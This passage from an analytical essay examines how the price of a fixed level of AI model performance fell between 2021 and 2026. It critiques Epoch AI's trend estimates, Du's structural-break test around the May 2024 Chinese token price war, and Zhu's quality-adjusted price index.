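
In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the same idea to more models and more tests. They found that prices fell much faster, and they thought the decline had sped up in 2024.

### Record lows and fitted lines

The study uses 36 prices, all blended three to one. Nine came from Epoch AI's own records and the rest from Artificial Analysis. The scores came from six benchmarks: MMLU, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the mathematics problems of MATH-500 and MATH level 5, the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models.

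The researchers set a threshold at each new record score on a benchmark. For each threshold, they kept only the models that reached the score at a lower price than every earlier model that had reached it. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these record-low prices and reported only fits with at least four prices, which left 21 series.

In the fitted trends, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. They fell slowest at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model of modest ability, and fastest at levels that models first reached in 2024. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year. The table shows four of the series, and its first and third rates were recalculated from Epoch AI's published prices.

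| Level | Period | Prices | First and last | Actual fall | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on MMLU | Nov 2021 – Oct 2024 | 9 | $60.00, $0.07 | 857-fold | 12-fold |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | Mar 2023 – Dec 2024 | 6 | $37.50, $0.12 | 312-fold | 40-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo on MATH-500 | Nov 2023 – Dec 2024 | 6 | $15.00, $0.12 | 125-fold | 170-fold |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | May – Dec 2024 | 4 | $7.50, $0.12 | 62-fold | 900-fold |

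The shortest series has the smallest total fall in price but the largest yearly rate. The price of GPT-4o's level of performance fell 62-fold in seven months. The 900-fold yearly rate comes from a regression that extends that pace to a full year, so no buyer saw a fall that large.

That number also depends heavily on the 12-cent price of one small model, Microsoft's Phi 4. Without Phi 4, the next record lows are DeepSeek-V3 at 48 cents and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 18 cents, and the fitted rate drops from 900 to about 150. Phi 4 sets the final price in nine of the 21 series, and all 21 series together contain 119 points drawn from the same 36 prices, so they are far from being independent measurements.

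Epoch AI's later *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gave a more cautious figure, a price drop of tenfold or more at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

### Twelve times cheaper in about a week

This evidence doesn't show whether any single fall in price was a discontinuity. AI Impacts measures discontinuities by how many years ahead of the previous trend they are, which can help here as long as the threshold is set in months rather than decades.

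GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond offers a good candidate. In Epoch AI's table, its price was $37.50 in March 2023, $15.00 in November 2023 and $6.00 on 26 February 2024, when the French company Mistral released Mistral Large. A week later it was 50 cents, thanks to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The sums are:

earlier rate = ln(37.50 ÷ 6.00) ÷ 0.956 years = 1.92 a year

size of the fall = ln(6.00 ÷ 0.50) = 2.48

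years ahead of trend = 2.48 ÷ 1.92 − 0.02 ≈ 1.3

A least-squares line through the three earlier prices gives 1.4 years instead.

Some of these prices and dates are wrong. DailyAI's *Mistral AI releases new model and chatbot to take on GPT-4* gives Mistral Large's launch price as $8 for input and $24 for output, a blend of $12.00. The $6.00 figure matches the $4 and $12 on Artificial Analysis' page on Mistral Large, which must be a later price. Haiku's date is also too early. Anthropic announced it on 4 March with two other Claude 3 models, but developers could not use it yet (Willison, *Claude 3*). It went on sale on 13 March (Willison 2024, *llm-claude-3 0.3*).

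The corrections barely change the answer, because Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic did put on sale on 4 March, also reached the score and happened to cost the same $6.00. The earlier rate becomes 1.88 a year, the fall takes nine days, and the new price is again 1.3 years ahead of trend. An analyst could also treat Sonnet and Haiku as one event, since Anthropic announced them together. On that reading, the price fell 24-fold in 16 days, from Mistral Large's true $12.00, and ended 2.6 years ahead of a slower trend.

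The more serious doubt is about quality, because Haiku scored 33.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, exactly the threshold. Epoch AI puts the standard error of such scores at around 3 points. It had no score for the original GPT-4, so it used a later version's score. Random guessing would get about 25 per cent. If Haiku had scored one point lower, the next record lows in the table would have been two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x22B at $1.20 on 17 April and Llama 3 70B at $0.89 on 18 April. By then, six weeks after Haiku, the series would have been about 0.9 years ahead of trend.

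The lowest price for GPT-4's level on the other benchmarks did not fall as much that March. Haiku missed GPT-4's rating on Chatbot Arena by 7 points (1,179 against 1,186) and its MMLU score by 15. It reached GPT-4's score on HumanEval, but the lowest price for that score was already 75 cents, so Haiku reduced it by only a third. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Haiku* promised half the cost of other models "in its performance tier" and did not present the model as a cheap GPT-4.

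The 12-fold fall in price applies to one test, so it doesn't show that the work people were giving to GPT-4 became 12 times cheaper that month.

### A cheap model that matched the flagship

For the second candidate discontinuity, the evidence that the models are of equal quality is stronger, but the evidence for the earlier price trend is weaker. The cheapest model that matched GPT-4 Turbo's score on MATH-500 cost $15.00 in November 2023 and $7.50 in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The price fell to $0.26 on 18 July, when OpenAI released the much smaller GPT-4o mini.

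earlier rate = ln(15.00 ÷ 7.50) ÷ 0.517 years = 1.34 a year

size of the fall = ln(7.50 ÷ 0.26) = 3.36

years ahead of trend = 3.36 ÷ 1.34 − 0.18 ≈ 2.3

GPT-4o mini scored 79 per cent, above the threshold of 74 and equal to GPT-4o. The earlier trend is based on only two prices, both OpenAI's list prices for its leading model. Any two points lie exactly on a line, so they don't show how far prices usually vary from the trend. Using the GPQA series' earlier rate of 1.88 instead, the fall would be 1.6 years ahead of trend, and using Epoch AI's median of 50-fold a year, it would be eight months ahead.

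GPT-4o mini also appears in Epoch AI's series for GPT-4 Turbo's level on MATH level 5 and on Chatbot Arena, but its lead over the trend is much smaller there, at 0.45 years. This is because those series list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 in May. That date is another error, because Google's *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (2024) announced cuts of 64 per cent on input and 52 per cent on output, effective from 1 October. Before the cuts, the blended price must have been between $4.56 and $6.08. With the price corrected to that range, GPT-4o mini is between 1.2 and 1.7 years ahead of trend on both benchmarks.

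There is therefore fairly good evidence that the price of a fixed mathematics score fell by more than a year's worth of progress in mid-2024. Again, the drop did not extend to every test. The cheapest model that matched GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond still cost $6.00 on the day GPT-4o mini went on sale, and the price did not fall below a dollar until December.

### What a step does to the fitted rate

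If these two steps were jumps, the price should have gone back to falling at roughly its old pace afterward. It seems to have done so, but there are few prices to judge from.

| | Fall per year before | Step | Fall per year after | Single fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's level, GPQA Diamond | 6.6-fold | 12-fold | 6.7-fold | 40-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo's level, MATH-500 | 3.8-fold | 29-fold | 6.7-fold | 170-fold |

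The price thus fell more slowly than the well-known rate of 40 times a year both before and after March 2024, because a straight line drawn through a sudden drop has to be steeper than the segments on either side. On a log scale, the nine days in March account for 43 per cent of the fall from $37.50 to 12 cents.

A forecaster who read the series as a steady trend would have expected another 40-fold fall the next year, while one who read it as a jump would have expected about a sevenfold fall. A third reading is that neither step was special and the series moves unevenly. Extrapolating Farmer and Lafond's link between speed and volatility to a rate of 1.88 suggests that ordinary variation over a year has a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.4 in log terms. The March step would then be 1.7 to 3 standard deviations, which is large but not extraordinary.

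### Steps and slopes that the method creates

Some of the unevenness comes from how analysts build these series. They track the lowest price to date, which changes only when a company releases a model or cuts a price, so it falls in steps even if providers' costs fall smoothly.

The score threshold makes the price drops bigger, as the range requirement did for transatlantic flights. In March 2024, a model priced near 50 cents scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, perhaps a few points more than its predecessors. Its price was not new, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had cost 75 cents since November 2023.

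Each series also tends to start at a high price, because the first model to reach a new score is usually its company's largest and most expensive and has no rival at that level. A smaller version often follows within months. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini 66 days after GPT-4o, and the lowest price for GPT-4o's level on MATH-500 fell 29-fold in that time. If OpenAI had released both models on the same day, the series would have started at 26 cents and shown no such fall, even though the technology would have been the same.

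Each series also ends at a new low, which makes the decline look faster because any later period without a price drop is left out. At GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, the price reached 12 cents in December 2024 and had not changed by 5 February 2025, the date of the last model in the data. The price fell at a rate of about 1,160-fold a year between its first and last records, but about 280-fold a year when measured up to February.

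With only four to seven prices in 20 of the 21 fits, these effects have no room to average out.

Benchmarks also introduce errors. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71 per cent and GPT-4 scored 67. Because the weaker model scored higher, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell from $37.50 to $3.25 within three months. Developers may also train on test questions by accident or tune their models to the tests, which Epoch AI thought had become more common since 2024. That would let cheap models reach the score thresholds early, which would look like faster progress in the same year that Epoch AI found an acceleration.

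### Did the fall speed up in 2024?

The median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when Cottier and colleagues excluded prices from before January 2024, which is evidence that the decline accelerated. They noted that rates had also risen overall at performance levels that models had reached before 2024, so newer series with faster declines don't fully explain the change.

Refitting the published table gives the same two medians but also shows that the comparison is fragile. Of the fourteen series that began before 2024 and still have four prices left afterwards, ten become steeper and four become flatter. Their median rate falls only slightly, from about 36-fold to about 32-fold, although their average log rate rises. The overall median is so sensitive because almost no series have rates near the middle. After the cut, eight have rates of 40-fold or less and the other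 eleven at least 180-fold.

Removing early prices can also steepen a fitted line by itself. At GPT-4 Turbo's level on Chatbot Arena, only one price is removed, the $15.00 from November 2023, but this also drops the six months before GPT-4o, when the price did not fall. The fitted rate of decline rises from about 250-fold to about 32,000-fold a year. The four remaining prices cover less than five months, during which the price actually fell 58-fold.

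In the series with the longest history, however, the price decline slowed. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU fell about 17-fold a year from November 2021 to December 2023, then only about 3.5-fold a year until October 2024. The decline also slowed in several other series for low scores. By then the cheapest models cost around 10 cents per million tokens, and there may have been little room for further cuts.

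Dating errors also distort the price trend for 2024. Epoch AI's table lists Gemini 1.5 Flash at 13 cents from 10 May. The technology news site Verdict gives its original price as $0.35 for input and $1.05 for output, a blend of about 53 cents. Google did not cut this price until 12 August (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*). This error affects seven series and the dating error for Gemini 1.5 Pro affects three more, so nearly half of all the series show a fall in May 2024 that came months later. (There was a real price war that May, in China.) Epoch AI meant to record later price changes separately, but it probably took some current prices from Artificial Analysis and matched them with release dates.

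The errors affect the long-run rates less than the timing. With the prices corrected and the gaps filled by the other qualifying models in the table, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond falls about 50-fold a year instead of 40-fold.

Later prices give little evidence that the acceleration lasted. Zhu tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability from January 2025 to July 2026. It fell at a log rate of 0.46 a year (1.6-fold) with the threshold at the median capability of January 2025, and 0.84 a year (2.3-fold) with the threshold at the 75th percentile. However, Zhu's series began with 14 and 7 models already above the two thresholds, whereas each of Epoch AI's began with a single expensive new model. The gap between 50-fold and twofold probably reflects both a slowdown and the choice of starting point, but the two studies cannot show how much each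 contributed.

### Coding tasks and open-weight models

On two coding benchmarks, costs fell at a rate close to Epoch AI's median. One of them, WeirdML, consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, for which a model writes code and improves it over five attempts. GPT-4's score from June 2023 cost about 60 cents per task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, later matched it for about 0.14 cents, some 430 times less. Across score levels from 5 to 55 per cent, the cost halved about every two months, which is a 64-fold drop per year. These are costs per task, so they already account for some models using more tokens than others.

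The estimate uses the lowest cost in every month, so months without a new low count as much as months with many releases. This removes some of the bias that comes from fitting a trend only to record lows. The expensive starting point still affects the estimate, which also uses summer 2025 prices for old models. Those prices may be too low for open-weight models.

The result depends heavily on the choice of regression. An ordinary regression of cost on date treats all scatter as error in the cost, while the reverse regression treats it as error in the date. The two-month figure comes from a compromise between the two.

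| Halving time in months | Error in cost | Compromise | Error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 2.37 | 1.99 | 1.67 |
| Aider Polyglot | 2.43 | 1.41 | 1.03 |

For WeirdML, estimates of the fall in price range from 33-fold to about 146-fold a year. For Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of data, they range from 31-fold to more than 3,000-fold. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explains 70 per cent of the variation for WeirdML and 42 per cent for Aider, which equals the ratio of the logarithms of the lowest and highest estimates in each case. A steady trend therefore describes WeirdML fairly well but Aider poorly, at least over so short a period.

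Open-weight models help separate margins from costs. Any company can host them, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of supply. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues) sorts models into three bands by their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fits a line to the record-low prices in each. Open-weight prices fell between 7-fold and 28-fold a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8, and the trends were similar across the bands. When proprietary models were added, the falls became much steeper in the higher bands and the trends changed slope around May 2024. The paper concludes that most of the extreme rates, from 100-fold to 1,000-fold, came from competition rather than cheaper production.

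Their later paper, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), supports this with better price data. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI. They found that the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attributed this lower rate to the denser data, the later period, and counting the tokens each model used. The rate still varied with the score, from 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores to 31-fold in the highest.

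Among models scoring between 40 and 60 per cent on GPQA Diamond, they found that the price of proprietary models dropped suddenly, but the price of open-weight models did not. They suspected that competition caused the drop, though they noted that no line fitted the prices in this range well. If they were right about the cause, the price fell suddenly without a matching fall in the cost of supply.

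Epoch AI's table contains some evidence against that explanation for the step of March 2024. Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond at 26 cents in June, and Mistral NeMo did so at 13 cents in July. If those prices are correctly dated, which is uncertain given the errors elsewhere in the table, then within about three months of Haiku's release, companies with little power to overcharge or subsidise were selling access to a model with the same score for half of Haiku's 50 cents. That would be hard to explain if Haiku's price had been far below the cost of supply. The table doesn't show what competitive hosts would have charged when Haiku appeared, because no open-weight model in it reached GPT-4's level until 17 April.

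## The token price war of May 2024

DeepSeek, an AI company financed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started a price war in China in May 2024. Its V2 model was so cheap that larger rivals cut their prices within days. OpenAI separately halved the price of its flagship model that month and released a very cheap small model in July. Mingdeng Du, an economist at Wuhan University, later tested token prices for a structural break and found the strongest sign of one in May 2024. That result is weaker than its published p-value suggests, and a change in the kinds of model on sale could have produced it.

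### Ten weeks of price cuts

DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May. DeepSeek's *Pricing* lists rates of 1 yuan ($0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan ($0.28) per million output tokens, for a blended price of $0.175 per million tokens. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the next cheapest commercial model was Claude 3 Haiku, with a blended price of $0.50.

KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China as Alibaba Cloud enters the fray* dates most of the Chinese cuts that followed. The start-up Zhipu AI cut its prices first, on 11 May. Four days later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched its Doubao model at 0.0008 yuan per thousand input tokens, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena with Doubao, Offering Ultra-Low Cost and Versatile Applications* (2024). On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model by 97 per cent, and about four hours later Baidu made two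 of its models free. The table converts yuan at about 7.25 to the dollar.

| Date in 2024 | Model | Earlier input price per million tokens | New input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | $0.14 |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | $0.69 | $0.14 |
| 13 May | OpenAI GPT-4o | $10 for GPT-4 Turbo | $5 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | new model | $0.11 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | $2.76 | $0.07 |
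| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | not free | free |
| 18 July | OpenAI GPT-4o mini | $0.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.15 |

Tencent and iFlytek soon joined in. Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* reports that each made its lightest model free and that Tencent cut the price of its top model, Hunyuan-Pro, by 70 per cent.

Many of the best Chinese models stayed expensive. Baidu charged 120 yuan per million output tokens for Ernie 4.0, sixty times DeepSeek's rate, and did not cut its flagship models' prices until July, according to the earnings call excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Good, Bad and Ugly of Baidu’s 2Q 2024 Earnings* (2024). The start-up 01.AI refused to join the price war and kept its newest model at 20 yuan.

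Separately, OpenAI priced GPT-4o at $5 for input and $15 for output, half the price of GPT-4 Turbo (*Announcing GPT-4o in the API!*), and reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code (*Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024). The saving was larger in some other languages because GPT-4o's tokenizer splits them into fewer tokens. A developer on OpenAI's forum counted almost 25 per cent fewer tokens for a Japanese recipe, which would make it about 62 per cent cheaper to process instead of 50.

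GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. OpenAI advertised it as more than 60 per cent cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the small model it replaced in ChatGPT (*GPT-4o mini*, 2024).

### Sixty prices and a search for the break

Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* uses 62 input prices from 2020 to 2026, gathered by hand from providers' price pages, industry reports and OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. OpenAI accounts for 22 of them, Anthropic for 14, and DeepSeek and Alibaba together for nine. The rest come from Google, Meta and xAI. The sample has no prices from ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent or Zhipu, so it leaves out most of the companies that fought the price war.

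Du sorted the models into three price tiers and fitted a steady exponential decline to each. The fits use 60 of the prices.

| Tier | Prices | Half-life in years | Fall in one year | Variation explained by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 | 47% | 19% |
| Mid, $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship, over $5 | 12 | 3.59 | 18% | 3% |
| All together | 60 | 1.32 | 41% | 24% |

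These trends fit the data poorly. In the flagship tier, the estimated decline is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which Du attributes to the high prices of reasoning models. Even in the mid tier, the date explains less than a third of the variation.

Fixed price bands would also hide part of the decline, because a model that became much cheaper would move to a lower tier instead of reducing the average in its own. But Du does not seem to have applied the bands strictly, since the paper's example of a mid-tier price path starts with GPT-4 at $30, six times the tier's upper limit. Either way, the half-lives describe the prices of models on the market, which fell much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability.

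Du combined all the prices into one series and ran a Chow test for a break at each candidate date. The F-statistic was highest for 1 May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005), with 16 prices before that date and 44 after. It was almost as high for 1 July 2024 (F = 5.29). Du concluded that better technology had been lowering prices gradually and that competition drove them down faster from May 2024.

Du connects the break with the releases of DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini came out in July, so it cannot explain why the best-fitting date is in May, although a July date fits almost as well. Du also credits GPT-4o with lowering the price of GPT-4's level of performance from $30 to $5. But Du's own price path shows that OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 Turbo for $10 since November 2023, so GPT-4o accounts only for the drop from $10 to $5.

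### Significance after a search

The p-value of 0.005 comes from the ordinary F distribution with 2 and 56 degrees of freedom, which is valid only if the break date was chosen in advance. Du searched for the date, so the right comparison is between k × F and Andrews's higher thresholds, where k is the number of parameters that may change. Here the level and the slope may both change, so the statistic is 2 × 5.736 = 11.47.

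In Andrews's corrected table, the 5 per cent threshold for two parameters is 11.72 when the search excludes the first and last 15 per cent of the sample, as is usual. Du's break therefore narrowly misses significance at the 5 per cent level but is significant at the 10 per cent level, where the threshold is 10.00. Interpolating between the two thresholds gives a p-value of about 0.055, roughly ten times the published one.

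Whether the break is significant depends on how much of the sample the search covered, which Du does not report. The break is significant if the search left out 20 per cent of the sample at each end, which gives a threshold of 11.26, but not if it left out 10 per cent, which gives 12.17. If Du searched every possible date, neither threshold applies. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* cites Andrews's result that the usual statistic then grows without limit as the sample gets larger, even when there is no break.

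Du predicted a break when cross-border price competition began, but did not say when that would be, and then chose May 2024 by its F-statistic. The ordinary p-value would stand if Du had named May 2024 in advance because the price war was in the news. Other dates could also have been explained easily. A peak in November 2023 would have coincided with GPT-4 Turbo, one in March 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku, and one in January 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that cost $0.55 for input when OpenAI's o1 cost $15.

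The thresholds may be too generous as well, since Du's series is short and has a time trend. Its errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the prices come from seven companies, and each presumably considers its old prices when setting new ones.

The test gives modest evidence that something in the series changed around the middle of 2024, but it does not show what. Du does not report the slopes before and after the break or the size of any jump. Without the slopes, readers cannot check the claim that prices fell faster afterwards.

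### Cheaper tokens or smaller models

An even larger problem is that the pooled series does not adjust for quality. It treats GPT-4o mini at $0.15 and GPT-4 Turbo at $10 as two prices for the same good. When companies sell more small models, the average price falls even if no company cuts a price.

An invented example with the same number of prices shows how strong this effect can be. Every large model always costs $10 and every small one 20 cents. Only one of the first 16 models is small, but 22 of the next 44 are, for a total of 23, the same number as in Du's economy tier. The geometric average price falls from $7.83 in the first group to $1.41 in the second. A test for a change in the average gives an F of 10.9, well above 8.68, the 5 per cent threshold for a searched date when one parameter may change, so it finds a break even though no model's price has changed.

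Du's test also allows for a trend, which would account for a gradual shift towards small models but not a sudden one. There are signs of a fairly sudden shift in the spring of 2024. In its account of the price war, KrASIA noted a new focus on smaller, cheaper models and cited Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's tiny Phi-3 Mini, both released that April.

Du's own figures show how much average prices depend on the mix of models. To measure how much more reasoning models cost, Du averaged the input prices of non-reasoning models in each quarter. The average was 18 cents in the third quarter of 2024, 80 cents in the fourth, $1.07 in the first quarter of 2025 and 43 cents in the second. It rose about sixfold from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, but no provider is known to have raised its prices that much. OpenAI charged at least $2.50 for GPT-4o in the third quarter of 2024,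 even after the August cut described in *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, so an average of 18 cents must come almost entirely from small models.

Price changes are much smaller when compared within the same model tier. The price of OpenAI's flagship halved in May, and the input price of its small model fell by 70 per cent in July. In the pooled series, by contrast, GPT-4o mini is priced at one sixty-seventh of GPT-4 Turbo.

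The mix of models could also have had the opposite effect on the slope after the break. Expensive reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and raise prices in the later part of the series. The trend after May 2024 may therefore be flatter than the one before it, which would be odd for a period of accelerating decline.

### Price cuts that the mix cannot explain

Some of the 2024 price decline was certainly real, because Alibaba cut the price of one existing model by a factor of 40 overnight, which a change in the mix of models cannot explain. But a cut this large may reflect how high the old price was. List prices are also a poor guide to what large customers had been paying, and Fortune (2024) noted that Chinese companies often slash prices to win market share.

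DeepSeek-V2 is better evidence, because its quality is known from independent tests. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)* gives it 121 points on the institute's capability index, level with Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The lowest price for Llama 3 70B in Epoch AI's earlier table was 89 cents on 18 April. Less than three weeks later, DeepSeek was charging 17.5 cents, about a fifth as much, for a model of similar ability. There is no earlier price trend for exactly this level of ability, but the price of GPT-4-level ability had been falling at a log rate of 1.88 a year before March 2024. At that rate, the fall from 89 to 17.5 cents would have taken about ten months longer.

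This price drop probably owed a good deal to technology, which fits poorly with the view that competition had taken over as the main cause. DeepSeek had redesigned the part of the model that keeps track of earlier text to use only 5 to 13 per cent of the usual memory, according to an interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang said that the company set the price slightly above its costs and was surprised by the reaction. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis found this plausible. In *OpenAI is doomed*, they calculated from DeepSeek's own speed figures that a fully used server with eight GPUs would earn $50.40 an hour from output tokens and cost about $15 an hour to run, so DeepSeek would cover the cost of the server at about 30 per cent of full use.

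The rivals' cuts are harder to interpret because the accounts conflict and come from interested parties. Liang thought the big companies had much higher costs and had ended up subsidising their customers. But people familiar with ByteDance's business told Xiao that Doubao still earned more than it cost to serve (*ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing*).

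Du's figures on market concentration don't show competition taking over in May 2024 either. They use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later, a drop of 29 per cent, and then to 2,290 by early 2025, another 29 per cent. Competition was increasing just as fast before the supposed break as after it. (The shares are estimates, since nobody outside the companies has full sales data.)

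### A productivity index made from list prices

The paper's strongest evidence that 2024 was unusual is a productivity index. Du gave each model a quality score from 0 to 100 and divided it by the model's blended price to get quality per dollar. A model's efficiency is its quality per dollar as a share of the best available. The index multiplies the change in the typical model's efficiency by the change in the best available quality per dollar.

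| Period | Catching up | Movement of the best | Productivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 0.73 | 2.91 | 2.13 |
| Early 2024 to late 2024 | 0.99 | 4.13 | 4.11 |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The middle period covers only three quarters, so its annualized rate is about 6.6-fold, three times as fast as the year before. The index partly accounts for quality, which the break test does not, and both point to the same year.

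Quality has very little influence on the index, however. In the sample of 318 models from March 2026, quality scores run from 35 to 95, a factor of less than three, while input prices differ by a factor of 15,000. The most efficient model is therefore nearly always one of the cheapest. Only two models were fully efficient, and both cost one cent per million tokens. Du found that changing the quality scores by 20 per cent left the ranking the same and took this as a sign of robustness, but it may only mean that price determines the ranking. The arrival of weak and very cheap models would also raise this index, so it has the same problem as the pooled series.

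The index also cannot separate the effects of technology from those of competition. It is calculated from list prices, so a provider that halves its price by accepting a lower profit margin appears to have doubled its productivity. Du attributes the movement of the best models in 2024 to technology, but elsewhere in the paper attributes the fall in prices from May of that year to competition. Both may have contributed, but the data do not show how much each did.

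The last row of the table is just as hard to accept at face value. Gundlach and colleagues, who held benchmark scores fixed, found that costs fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, which includes the year when Du's index hardly moved. Du's three figures multiply to a ninefold gain from early 2023 to late 2025, but the paper also reports a 99.3 per cent fall in cost at equal quality over the same period, which is about 140-fold. Du does not explain the difference.

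Even taken literally, the index would be evidence against a lasting acceleration. It shows a burst in 2024 followed by a year of almost no progress, which looks more like a jump than the permanently faster decline Du describes. The lowest list prices in the Chinese market also fit a jump better. When ByteDance released Doubao-1.5 Pro in January 2025, eight months after the price war, Xiao reported that it still cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens.

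## A quality-adjusted price index, January 2025 to July 2026

Du's break test treated small and large models as the same product, so a change in the mix of models could look like a fall in price. Zhu's hedonic index avoids this by comparing models of equal measured capability. It also uses 21,024 list prices from 86 providers, compared with Du's 62 prices.

In the November 2026 version of the paper, the quality-adjusted index fell 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (a log rate of 0.51). A matched-model index of the same market fell only 7 per cent a year (a log rate of 0.07). Two months account for half of the quality-adjusted fall, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. The decline was much faster in the first version, dated September, partly because the data source changed in the final month.

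### From test scores to a capability scale

No single benchmark covers all the models on sale since 2024. Old tests become too easy for new models, and nobody goes back to run every old model on the new tests. Zhu therefore combined 4,605 scores, from 782 models on 64 benchmarks, using this equation:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + ε

Here s is a model's score on one benchmark, as a share of the maximum. The left side is the log-odds of that score, which is 0 for a score of 50 per cent and about 2.2 for 90 per cent. The model's capability is θ and the benchmark's difficulty is d, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The discrimination, a, is how sharply scores rise with capability, and ε is the residual. Each model has one θ for all its benchmarks, so models that took different tests can be compared.

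Zhu fixed the scale by setting a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond. Models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 should score 50, 73 and 88 per cent on it. On a hypothetical test that is harder (d = 1.5) and sharper (a = 2), they should score 5, 27 and 73 per cent.

Ten benchmarks with enough scores from both before and after July 2024 link the older models to the newer ones. Zhu fitted these ten first and kept their values fixed while adding the other 54, so any flaw in the ten affects the whole scale. Some of the ten are open to doubt. Developers reported about a quarter of all the scores themselves, mostly on the older benchmarks.

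### From capability to price

These capability estimates then enter the hedonic regression of list prices:

ln(price) = α + βθ + δ + error

The price is a three-to-one blend, and the constant α sets its general level. If β, the capability premium, is 0.5, one more unit of capability goes with a price 1.65 times as high. The index follows changes in δ, the term for each month.

In the first version, the premium fell over time from 0.79 to 0.45, so a one-unit lead in capability went from 2.2 times the price to 1.6 times. To allow for this, Zhu ran the regression on a 13-month window, moved the window forward one month at a time, and kept only the last monthly change from each. The first window, February 2024 to February 2025, gives the change from January to February 2025. Eighteen such changes make up the index to July 2026.

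Because every month has its own δ, the errors average out to zero within each month. Each change therefore splits exactly into a price part and a quality part:

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Suppose the average list price rises by 5 per cent in a month (0.05 in logs), average capability rises by 0.4 and the premium is 0.5. The change in δ is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.15, so quality-adjusted prices fall by 14 per cent although list prices rise.

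Both averages move when models enter or leave the market, even if no provider changes a price. The matched-model index misses that movement, as it did with Intel's chips. The averages also weight all models equally, regardless of how much they sell, because public sales data are too sparse to weight them by sales. In the first version, the regressions could use only 6,158 of the prices, for 500 models, because the rest had no capability estimate.

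### How certain the rate is

| Estimate | Log rate per year | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted index | 0.51 | 40% |
| Lower end of its interval | 0.11 | 10% |
| Upper end of its interval | 0.89 | 59% |
| Slowest alternative treatment | 0.34 | 29% |
| Fastest alternative treatment | 0.89 | 59% |
| Matched-model index | 0.07 | 7% |

The alternative treatments differ in which benchmarks they include and how they handle errors in θ. Noise in an explanatory variable flattens a regression's slope, so if a fifth of the variation in measured capability is noise, the estimated premium is about a fifth too small. That makes the quality part too small, so the index falls too slowly.

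Even 0.89 means prices fell only 2.4-fold a year, much less than the 5- to 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found. Their figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the best offer, whereas Zhu's index averages over everything on sale, including old models whose providers never cut the price.

### Two months with half the fall

At 0.51 a year, the total fall over 18 months is 0.77, an average of 0.043 a month. Two months account for about half of that total, and the other sixteen average 0.024. New models entered the data in both of those months, including DeepSeek-R1 in the first and GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, in the second.

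The largest monthly fall was 0.23, or 21 per cent. This equals 5.4 months of average progress (0.23 ÷ 0.043), and because it took one month, it put the index a little over four months ahead of trend. The average includes the two months with the largest falls. At the average rate of the other sixteen months, the same fall equals more than nine months of progress.

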